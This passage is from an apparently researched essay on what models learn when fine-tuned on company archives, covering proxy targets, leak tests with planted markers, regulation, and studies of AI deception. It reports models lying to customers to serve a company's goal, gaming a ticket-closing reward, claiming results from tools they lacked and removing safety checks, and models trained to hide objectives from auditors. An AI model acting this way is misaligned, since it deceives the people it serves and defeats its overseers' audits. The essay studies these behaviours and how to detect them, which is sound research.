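The format of the training data probably matters too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to cheat for rewards while playing a character such as a competitor. When they first trained the character to respond more like the model's default persona, the gap between cheating in and out of character fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. An email signed by a named employee is fairly unlike the default persona. But companies often convert tickets into conversations in which the assistant gives the employee's answer, and this should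 make the employee's habits more likely to spread.

Wang and colleagues also tested human-written data, and their results are the most reassuring evidence about training on archives. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure functions from public software, on wrong answers to maths problems, and on flawed answers to general questions. Some of the models became incoherent and gave a few nasty answers, but models trained on good human data did nearly the same. Once the incoherent models were excluded, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and the pattern associated with dubious characters was barely active. Most of the alarming results, by contrast, come from training on deliberately wrong answers written by a language model.

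This makes it unlikely that ordinary mistakes in a company's files would turn a model malicious. It is less informative about inherited objectives, because the human datasets had errors but no consistent purpose behind them. A programmer who leaves a security hole has usually made an honest mistake, which a helpful character could also make, whereas a refund desk that always offers vouchers first is following a policy. The test also looked for malice, which a model that had adopted a company's objectives need not show.

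In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that cheated their tests. The model scored zero on the same measure of misalignment, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that slowed its work. The standard questions could also miss an aim learned from company records, especially if the aim appears only when the model works on tickets or emails that resemble the training data.

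A seller also cannot remove the influential records once for every buyer. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. Methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data can help find these examples, but each developer has to run them on its own model.

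## When a company's measures of success stand in for good conduct

Good service is hard to measure, so companies track a proxy, which is something close to it that they can count. Call centres commonly track the length of calls, sales teams the number of sales, some insurers the share of claims denied, and airlines the share of flights that leave on time. A refund desk that always offers vouchers first probably does so because a manager tracks how much cash it pays out.

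A company's measures of success shape what it writes down. An insurer's file shows that an adjuster denied a claim and how much that saved, but seldom whether the patient went without treatment. An airline's departure log records a success if a plane leaves on time, even with forty bags still on the ground. Staff also learn to produce the records that their managers reward. In 2016 US authorities fined Wells Fargo because employees trying to meet sales targets had opened possibly as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. Those accounts looked like sales in the bank's database until someone investigated.

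A company's archive contains plenty of evidence about what conduct the company rewarded, but much less about whether that conduct was right. If the company failed, its measures of success may have served neither its customers nor its owners. Landymore, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, asks whether the practices of a company that went out of business are the best preparation for succeeding in business.

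### Goodhart's law in 1,000 support tickets

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. For example, a closed support ticket usually means that someone fixed the problem, but once bonuses depend on the number of closed tickets, staff have a reason to close tickets without fixing the problems.

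Suppose an archive contains 1,000 support tickets labelled "resolved". In 800 of them, an engineer spent at least ten minutes fixing the fault. In the other 200, an agent sent a stock reply suggesting a restart and closed the ticket within three minutes.

If the developer fine-tunes a model on all 1,000 tickets, one example in five shows an agent closing a ticket without a fix. The share is higher for hard problems, because agents are most likely to give up on those. Suppose 250 of the tickets concern a difficult network fault, and agents closed 150 of those without fixing it. The stock reply is then the most likely response to this fault, at 60%, and a model that always gives its most likely response will send it every time. Only 50 of the other 750 tickets lack a fix, so the model will look competent in most tests.

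The developer might instead try to learn from the best work by keeping only the 250 tickets that staff resolved fastest. Those include all 200 stock replies, so the share of tickets without a fix rises from 20% to 80%.

A badly scored training environment does even more damage. Suppose the checking program gives one point for each closed ticket. An honest attempt by the model fixes the fault and closes the ticket 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 on average. Closing the ticket immediately, without fixing anything, always scores 1, so training favours doing that. If the model learns to do this every time, its measured performance rises from 90% to 100% while the share of customers who get a fix falls from 90% to zero.

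Better labels help, and the developer could get them by dropping tickets that customers reopened within a week. But if only 60 of the 200 customers without a fix reopened their tickets, 140 of the remaining 940 tickets, or about 15%, would still have no fix, because someone who gave up looks the same in the records as a satisfied customer. Testing whether the fault is gone, as the checking program did in the earlier login example, comes much closer to measuring what the company wanted.

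### Health costs and health needs

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy in institutional records comes from American health care and predates today's general models. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

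The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors considered anyone else above the 55th percentile for enrolment.

The researchers compared these scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so any program that predicted spending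 correctly would have underestimated how ill Black patients were. The reasons for the lower spending probably include worse access to care and less trust in doctors.

The software did not use race, so removing race from its data could not have helped. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain in a *Nature* comment (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that a parole program that ignores ethnic origin may still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect biased policing. De-identifying a company's archive has the same limit, because it hides who the customers were but not how the company treated them. Routine checks might also miss the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a proxy, since cost is well measured and reliable.

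Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of target mattered by training new predictors on the same data with the same method, changing only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. The chronic-illness predictor was modestly worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

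A more widely quoted figure, that removing the bias would raise the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available when a prediction is made, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could have achieved.

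Human review corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The doctors could see medical records, but only reviewed those of patients the software had already selected.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. This weakness is smaller than it seems, because the manufacturer repeated the analysis on national data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A trial version of the algorithm that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the bias by 84%.

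### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon had a similar problem with its own records. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, describes a team that began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018), so resemblance to past applicants became a proxy for talent.

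Amazon's team built 500 models for particular jobs and places, each trained to recognize about 50,000 terms. According to NYSSCPA's *Amazon Discards Computer Program for Vetting Resumes Because of Its Bias* (2018), the models gave little weight to technical skills, which most applicants listed, and scored CVs higher for verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. They also marked down CVs containing the word "women's", for example in a mention of being captain of a women's chess club.

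Amazon noticed the bias in 2015 and made the programs treat such words as neutral. It gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The evidence is weaker than for the hospital software because it comes from unnamed insiders and no outside researcher tested the programs.

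Both systems were predictors that produced a single score, and their developers could try to repair them by choosing a better target. A general model fine-tuned on an archive has no such target to replace, because the company's proxies are scattered through thousands of messages. It also has knowledge from pretraining that the hospital software lacked. A current general model can explain, if asked, why low spending on a patient doesn't prove good health. That knowledge might help it avoid adopting a proxy, though a model that can explain why a practice is wrong can still imitate it. The two cases are therefore only weak evidence about what a chatbot would learn from an insurer's mail. They are more relevant to training environments, where a checking program produces a single score and the developer decides what it measures.

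### Training language models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a language model is trained for commercial success. The title refers to a 2014 essay that used Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

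A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, they used GPT-4o to check the model's texts about new products, candidates and articles for false claims.

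These are the results for the second method. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
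| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales texts in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The abstract, which is the best-known summary of these results, makes them sound larger and tidier than they are. It links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is a gain in win rate, in percentage points, and does not measure how many more products a shop would sell. It also comes from the first training method, while the 14.0% comes from the second. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The abstract's figures for elections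 combine results from two models.

Success did not clearly require dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more readers. The rise in Qwen's false posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, is the most worrying result, but it depended on the audience and the training method. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of biographies. They also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all measures and both training methods, bad conduct increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric rose with both audiences, but the average rate of election disinformation did not change with the second. Populism is also a debatable measure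 of bad conduct in a campaign statement.

Later experiments only partly support the finding. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over goods such as rice and soap, with a private price limit for each buyer and seller. Training for profit made the models better at bargaining and less honest across several training set-ups. When buyer and seller trained together, the result favoured the seller and reduced the total gain from trade. However, commercial models without this training were already misleading. On a scale where 0 is outright lying and 2 is withholding information without lying, models that knew both price limits scored between about 1.0 and 1.3. People also expect a haggler to hide the lowest price he would accept, so hiding it is a milder fault than inventing a product feature.

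The main evidence on the other side comes from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduces a test called KnownLieBench. A model acts as a customer service agent, with a written policy and a customer's file. In the scored cases, the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund to her card, and a separate question confirms that the model knows this. The model then reads in a private note that the company wants to avoid paying. The test measures how often the model makes a false claim to the customer.

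The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B towards the company's side in five ways, including on conversations that had ended as the company wanted. The model lied in about half the cases before training. Afterwards its lie rate was 0 to 8 percentage points higher, and these increases could all be due to chance. Training on conversations in which customers got what they were owed had a clearer effect, cutting the lie rate from 51% to 40%. These results do not refute El and Zou, because the training runs were small and the model had less room to get worse. It also had fewer examples of the company's side to learn from, since only 10% of the practice conversations had ended the company's way, compared with 49% that ended the customer's way. Still, training for a company's benefit does not reliably make a model less honest.

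None of these models learned its aim from company records. They trained mostly on text that they or similar models had written, and the choice of which text to reward depended on simulated customers, profits or a judge. The nearest equivalent in business would be fine-tuning a model only on emails that led to a sale. People would have written the emails, but the selection would work the same way, and the company would seldom know which of them had misled the customer.

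### When the goal is in the prompt

KnownLieBench's main results show how eighteen models behaved when the researchers told them what a company wanted but did not retrain them. With the private note, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied about what customers were owed, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of cases, depending on how trusting the simulated customer was. The average was about 25%, and it rose to 69% when the prompt told the models to deny the entitlement and make up a reason.

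The note did not mention lying, but it was forceful. In the refund cases, it told the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". The lie rate also includes false claims about side issues, such as an invented fee. In about a third of the conversations with a lie, the agent at some point told the customer about the option she was entitled to. Leaving those conversations out of the lie rate lowers its average from 21.9% to 14.7% for the fifteen models with full transcripts.

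*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests seven models on software projects under similar pressure. The rate of what it calls active deception was 49.9% with a neutral prompt, 55.6% when the prompt offered a reward, and 68.5% when it applied pressure, though not every model changed in the same direction. The stated incentive explains only the increase, since the rate was already close to half with the neutral prompt.

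These experiments show how far a model will go to serve a goal that someone has just given it, but they do not show that it inherited the goal from its training data. In KnownLieBench's control condition, the note asked only for an accurate resolution under the policy, and none of the models with published control results lied more than 2.1% of the time. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the company's aim must have come from the note. A model with an inherited objective would push for store credit even with the neutral note. It would also be harder to correct, because an auditor can find and delete an instruction in a prompt but can't do the same with an objective in the weights.

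Prompted tests still matter to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own files, because the company will probably also instruct the model about costs and targets. A model that readily lies to meet a stated target could do harm even if it inherited no objectives from those files.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a general model on a real company's archive and then tested its values. The teams that fine-tuned models on the Enron emails were measuring memorization and privacy protection, so it is unknown whether those models also became more willing to mislead a customer or please a boss. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because large models have already learned in pretraining that Enron was a fraud. Training on its emails might lead a model to act like a corporate villain, much as training on harmless biographical details about Hitler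 led a model to adopt his persona, even if the company's targets had no effect.

The closest work, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), describes a sales agent called Javo. Its developer fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 4.6 million real conversations in which people wanted to buy or book something. The model first learned to write the seller's next message, then to prefer messages that were followed by progress towards a sale over those after which the customer stalled or left. A further 34,000 examples taught it limits, such as never offering a discount that the shop's policy doesn't allow.

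Tannenbaum tested versions of the model with different parts of this training. The last column comes from a test of whether an agent follows a shop's policy and completes customers' requests correctly.

| Version | Sales skill, out of 10 | Policy and task test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.73 | 65% |
| Imitating sellers | 6.51 | 70% |
| Imitation and preference for progress towards a sale | 7.13 | 58% |
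| The same, with examples of limits | 7.01 | 73% |

Imitating real sellers improved the model on both tests. The loss came when training rewarded progress towards a sale, and the examples of limits more than reversed it while barely reducing sales skill. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer should worry less about the records themselves than about selecting them by a company's measure of success, such as by keeping only the fastest support tickets.

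In a trial on 100 websites, the finished agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2 using the same tools, instructions and output filter.

These results warrant caution, partly because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and the paper reports no independent statistical review. The policy test measures competence as well as good conduct, so a falling score may not mean the model became less honest. The training data consisted of conversations with customers and did not include the internal mail in which managers set targets and staff discuss how to meet them. No one tested whether the model favoured sellers outside its job, for example when a user asked for neutral advice about whether to buy something.

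### Care, dissent and legitimate aims

One reply to these worries is that company archives record much more than the pursuit of targets. Support agents waive fees for customers in trouble, lawyers tell managers what they may not do, and engineers refuse to release unsafe work. Even Enron's emails include dissent. Vincent Kaminski, who ran its research group, objected to the partnerships the company used to hide losses, and his mailbox is one of the largest in the public collection. Training a model on a whole archive would therefore include examples of people resisting the company's measures as well as people serving them.

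This is a fair point against assuming that any archive will corrupt a model, and Javo's improvement from plain imitation is consistent with it. But people who object to something at work often do so by phone or in person because they don't want a written record. Selecting records by results also removes much of the good conduct. When an honest salesperson tells customers that a cheaper product will do, or that they don't need one, the conversation ends with a smaller sale or none, and a developer who keeps only successful sales discards that example.

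Another reply is that serving a company's aims is often what its customers and owners want from a model. Refusing a refund can be correct. In 48 of KnownLieBench's 112 cases, the customer isn't entitled to what she asks for, and an agent that paid everyone would fail those cases. Selling more doesn't have to hurt buyers either. In the Javo trial, customers returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% on the same sites without an agent, and complaints did not rise. Even the hospital software had a legitimate purpose, since saving money was one goal of the care programme. It did harm because hospitals treated a forecast of spending as a measure of illness.

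An airline may reasonably train its refund agent to offer a voucher first when a flight is cancelled, provided the agent tells passengers about the cash refund they are owed. Passengers who write to the airline know that the agent represents it. But someone who asks a general model for advice about the same flight has no reason to expect the answer to reflect the airline's preferences, and probably won't know that the model was trained on the airline's correspondence.

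## Testing and supervising models trained on company records

Someone who reads a single answer can seldom spot a leak or a bias. The developer can spot them much more easily because it knows which records went into training and can compare thousands of answers.

### Planted markers

Developers can test for leaks by adding invented emails to the archive before training, each containing a random string such as a ten-digit account number, and then trying to get the trained model to produce these strings. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced these markers, usually called canaries, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) and applied the method to Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes people's sentences, which Google had trained on users' emails. A leaked canary harms nobody, and the model is very unlikely to have produced it by chance. The tester also knows exactly how many copies the training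 data contained.

Suppose the model gives out none of *n* markers. If its true leak rate were 1%, this would happen with probability $0.99^n$. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs

$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 markers. A handy approximation is that the highest plausible leak rate is three divided by the number of markers, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one marker does come out, the developer needs 473 in total to keep the limit at 1%. Small tests therefore prove less than they seem to. Noor and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B gave out none of 50 details that had appeared once in training, but that result is compatible with a leak rate of up to 5.8%.

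Even a 1% limit may be too loose, because it would allow 10,000 account numbers to leak from an archive that contains a million.

The limit also covers only records that resemble the markers. The same Gemma model gave out 90% of the details that appeared ten times, so a developer that planted each marker once would have missed most of the danger. The developer would do better to plant 300 markers once, another 300 ten times and another 300 fifty times, and to report the three results separately. It should add the markers before removing duplicates and identifying details, so that the test covers those steps too. The test might show, for example, that the scrubbing program replaced only 290 of 300 invented phone numbers.

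To test whether a model leaks a secret such as a supplier's discount, the developer can invent a supplier, mention its discount in 300 differently worded emails in the training data, and then ask the model for the figure. Random strings are a poor test for this kind of secret because a model can reveal it in any wording. A model might guess 10% for any supplier, so the developer also has to ask about invented suppliers that never appeared in the training data.

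### Extraction tests before release

To measure how much a model memorizes from real records, the developer sets some aside before training, say one email thread in twenty. It has to set aside whole threads because replies quote earlier messages. After training, the developer gives the model the openings of 10,000 training records and 10,000 set-aside records. If the model completes 3% of the training records and 0.4% of the others, memorization probably accounts for about 2.6 of the 3 percentage points.

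The developer should count leaks of account numbers, health details and contract terms separately, since legal disclaimers can dominate an overall average. It should also decide beforehand what result would stop the release. For some records, a single leak should be enough, such as an answer hinting that a bank had filed a suspicious activity report on a customer.

One try per record is too few if users will receive randomly sampled answers. Detecting a text that the model produces 1% of the time takes about 300 samples, as with the markers. Cooper and colleagues calculate that estimating how often near-copies appear takes about 100,000 samples per record when the probability is 0.001.

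Their more efficient method builds likely continuations one token at a time. A program extends each partial continuation with its 40 most probable next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable results, and repeats until the passage ends. It then adds the probabilities of the finished continuations that nearly match the record. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The total may underestimate the true probability but can't exceed it, because the program discards less likely continuations. A high total therefore proves that a record can leak, but a record with a low total may still leak. For some passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near-copy was over 0.85.

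A buyer that receives only scrubbed records can test whether its model repeats them, but it can't check whether the model has worked out a name that the contractor removed. Someone who still has the originals, such as the contractor or an independent reviewer, would have to do that, and they would also need access to the trained model. A review that ends when the contractor delivers the files can't include this check.

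### Testing again after fine-tuning

A good test result applies only to the weights that were tested. As the experiments on VaultGemma and on unlearning showed, later fine-tuning can add new leaks, and even rounding the weights can bring back text that unlearning seemed to have removed. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests each time the model is fine-tuned, merged with LoRA weights or compressed. If customers may fine-tune the model themselves, the developer should first try to recover the markers by fine-tuning it.

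A team that repeatedly tests a model and adjusts its training until the markers stay hidden may end up with a model that withholds the markers but little else. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Someone outside the team should therefore keep a second set of markers and use it only for the final test.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Leak tests compare a model's answer with a known text, but there is no such text for an inherited objective, and the developer may not know which objective to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it.

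The model's objective was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers in training, including by exploiting that program's supposed flaws, which it had learned about from invented documents. One supposed flaw was that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Further training taught the model not to reveal what it was doing. Three of the teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

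Access to the training data would also help in auditing a model trained on company records, because an auditor could search the archive for memos about targets. But the documents in the experiment described the flaws openly, while the refund desk's emails might never mention a target.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared audit methods on many more models in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting itself or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught half the models the behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it. They then trained all the models to deny it, some with a stronger method than others.

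The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
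| Supplying the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reading 50 conversations from an automatic safety test | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools requires the weights, but they all require control over the raw text around a conversation, which ordinary chat services don't offer. This requirement may explain the apparent conflict with the failure of Marks's fourth team. The agents also had no access to the training data, which had helped the successful teams. An auditor who can only chat with a finished product is therefore badly placed to find a hidden objective.

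Having the model write the user's side worked especially well on models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent used this tool, the models wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the models treated staff from different laboratories, and it found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on each of two models. It rarely found the bias with chat alone. A model trained on the refund desk's tickets might similarly write messages from passengers asking for refunds.

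How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had weaker training in denial, and 22.2% of the time on models that learned from examples and had stronger training in denial. An email archive consists mostly of examples, so an objective learned from it might be among the harder ones to find.

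On the other hand, nobody would have trained such a model to deny its objective. But the behaviours in AuditBench came from deliberate, narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave clear traces inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that tendencies a model develops less directly may be harder to detect. It is unclear which difference matters more. With success rates like these, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

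### A direct experiment

Someone who has the archive can narrow the search, because the company's measures of success suggest what to look for. For the airline, a researcher could fine-tune three copies of one model, using the same settings and amount of text for each.

- The first copy trains on the archive as it stands.
- The second trains on a neutral archive, with the same requests and office style but with replies that give passengers what the policy entitles them to.
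- The third trains on the archive without its incentive-laden records, such as memos about refund targets, discussions of bonuses, and managers' praise for low payouts. Other records of the same length replace them.

The neutral archive is the hardest to obtain because nearly every company has targets. A language model could write it by changing the decisions in the airline's replies. It should also rephrase the replies in the other two versions without changing their decisions. Otherwise, a difference between the copies might come from machine-written text, which accounts for most of the alarming results on emergent misalignment.

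The base model's training data should be public, so that the researcher can check that it doesn't include the company's records or much news about the company. Enron would be a poor choice of company because the data probably includes both. The researcher should train each version several times from different random starting points, because fine-tuning results vary between runs.

Each test question concerns a cancelled flight where a voucher would save the airline money but cash would be better for the passenger. No prompt mentions a target. The model acts as the airline's refund agent in one set of questions and as a neutral adviser in another. Some questions should look like support tickets, because a bias may appear only when the format resembles the training data. A separate question checks whether the model knows about the right to a refund. The judges don't know which copy wrote which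 answer. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of answers that favour the airline requires about 700 answers per copy in each set.

Suppose the original model, acting as a neutral adviser, steers 5% of passengers towards the voucher. The three copies might then give results like these:

| Full archive | Neutral archive | Without incentive records | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
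| 20% | 5% | 6% | Inheritance, mainly from the records about incentives |
| 20% | 5% | 19% | Inheritance, mainly from ordinary replies, or a filter that missed many incentive records |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | An effect of fine-tuning on office text in general, and so evidence against inheritance |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | Evidence against inheritance, at least of any large effect |

If the model favored vouchers only when acting as the refund agent, that would be evidence against its having inherited the airline's objective, because it would just be doing the job the way the airline's staff did. The researcher also needs questions where the voucher is the better choice, for instance because it is worth twice the fare and the passenger flies every month. If the copy trained on the full archive wrongly recommends cash on these questions as often as it wrongly recommends vouchers on the others, its advice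 has become less accurate overall rather than biased toward the airline.

Removing the incentive records also removes facts about refunds, so the third copy might answer differently because it knows less. The question about the passenger's rights partly controls for this. A test on one airline's archive also can't establish whether other companies' records would have the same effect, but a clear result in either direction would still be better than the present evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* used no company records, so it can't replace this experiment.

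Fine-tuning a small open model with LoRA would cost little, but outside researchers lack an archive they are allowed to use. A buyer such as Google or micro1 could run the experiment on records it already has, and a court or a regulator could make that a condition of a sale. Developers that also use the records for training environments should repeat the test after training in those environments, because in Hu and colleagues' experiment some effects of documents became visible only after training that rewarded cheating.

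### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banking is a natural place to look for supervision, because examiners have long asked banks how they test their models. From 2011, the main US text was the guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

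A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", but much of the guidance would suit a model trained on company records. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. Under the guidance, a bank would normally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and learn what data a vendor used to develop it. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

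Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks' risk management, and that the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. But those general expectations don't specify how many markers a bank should plant. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to work out many of the problems of AI themselves.

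The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). Under the framework, examiners should judge a system by the harm it could do and how much it is allowed to decide by itself, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

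Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may track where its data came from, who can open it and how long the bank keeps it, and may do the same for new data such as prompts, outputs and logs. The OCC framework uses "may" throughout because it sets no requirements for banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

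None of the OCC framework's sixteen headings concerns a model's objectives, although an examiner could raise them under "defined purpose" or "testing". The older style of model review might miss a bad proxy even if the agencies extended it to generative models. Under the April guidance, a bank assesses performance against the model's own objectives. The hospital software did well by that standard, and only a reviewer who questioned cost as its objective would have found the fault.

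### Training-data documentation in the European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from, how they selected it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation.

Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template requires little detail about private data. If a dataset from a third party isn't publicly known, the developer can describe it in general terms. A former employee of a small startup would probably not learn from the summary that a model had trained on her messages.

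These duties mostly do not apply to companies that fine-tune a model on their own mail. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. LoRA fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, although models memorize small datasets most heavily during fine-tuning.

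The act goes further for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where developers will have to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement fits misleading proxies better than anything in the US guidance. It would have made Amazon's team state that it was treating resemblance to past applicants as a sign of talent. But that part of the act had not taken effect by early December 2026, and handling airline refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

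### The US bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills that members of Congress have proposed on the most advanced models. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power | Notable limit |
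|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval | Covers advanced models only |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

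Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, said it would focus on the handful of companies building the most advanced models. The bill included independent audits, incident reports and public descriptions of each model, with requirements that grew with the size of the developer.

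These bills could matter for a general model trained on purchased archives. Evaluators with access to the weights could look for leaks and hidden objectives while testing for graver dangers. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might cover an agent that wrongly denied refunds, if a court treated the customer as a third party. But a bank that fine-tuned a small open model on its tickets would very likely fall outside all three bills. Hashim and colleagues mention no provisions on where training data comes from or whether the people who wrote it agreed to its use.

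Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that a Washington state bill, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would prohibit employers from selling even de-identified workplace records. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complained that employers can now treat staff emails like scrap metal.

### What privacy review leaves out

A privacy review examines whether someone could link a record to a person, not what a model would learn to favour. In the Spirit case, the independent reviewer checks only the risk of re-identification. The lawmakers' letter that Representative Hoyle's office published included no request about how the model would treat passengers, and EPIC also opposed the sale on privacy grounds. That focus was reasonable given the law and their own concerns, but a fully anonymous archive could still contain thousands of replies that steer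 passengers away from refunds.

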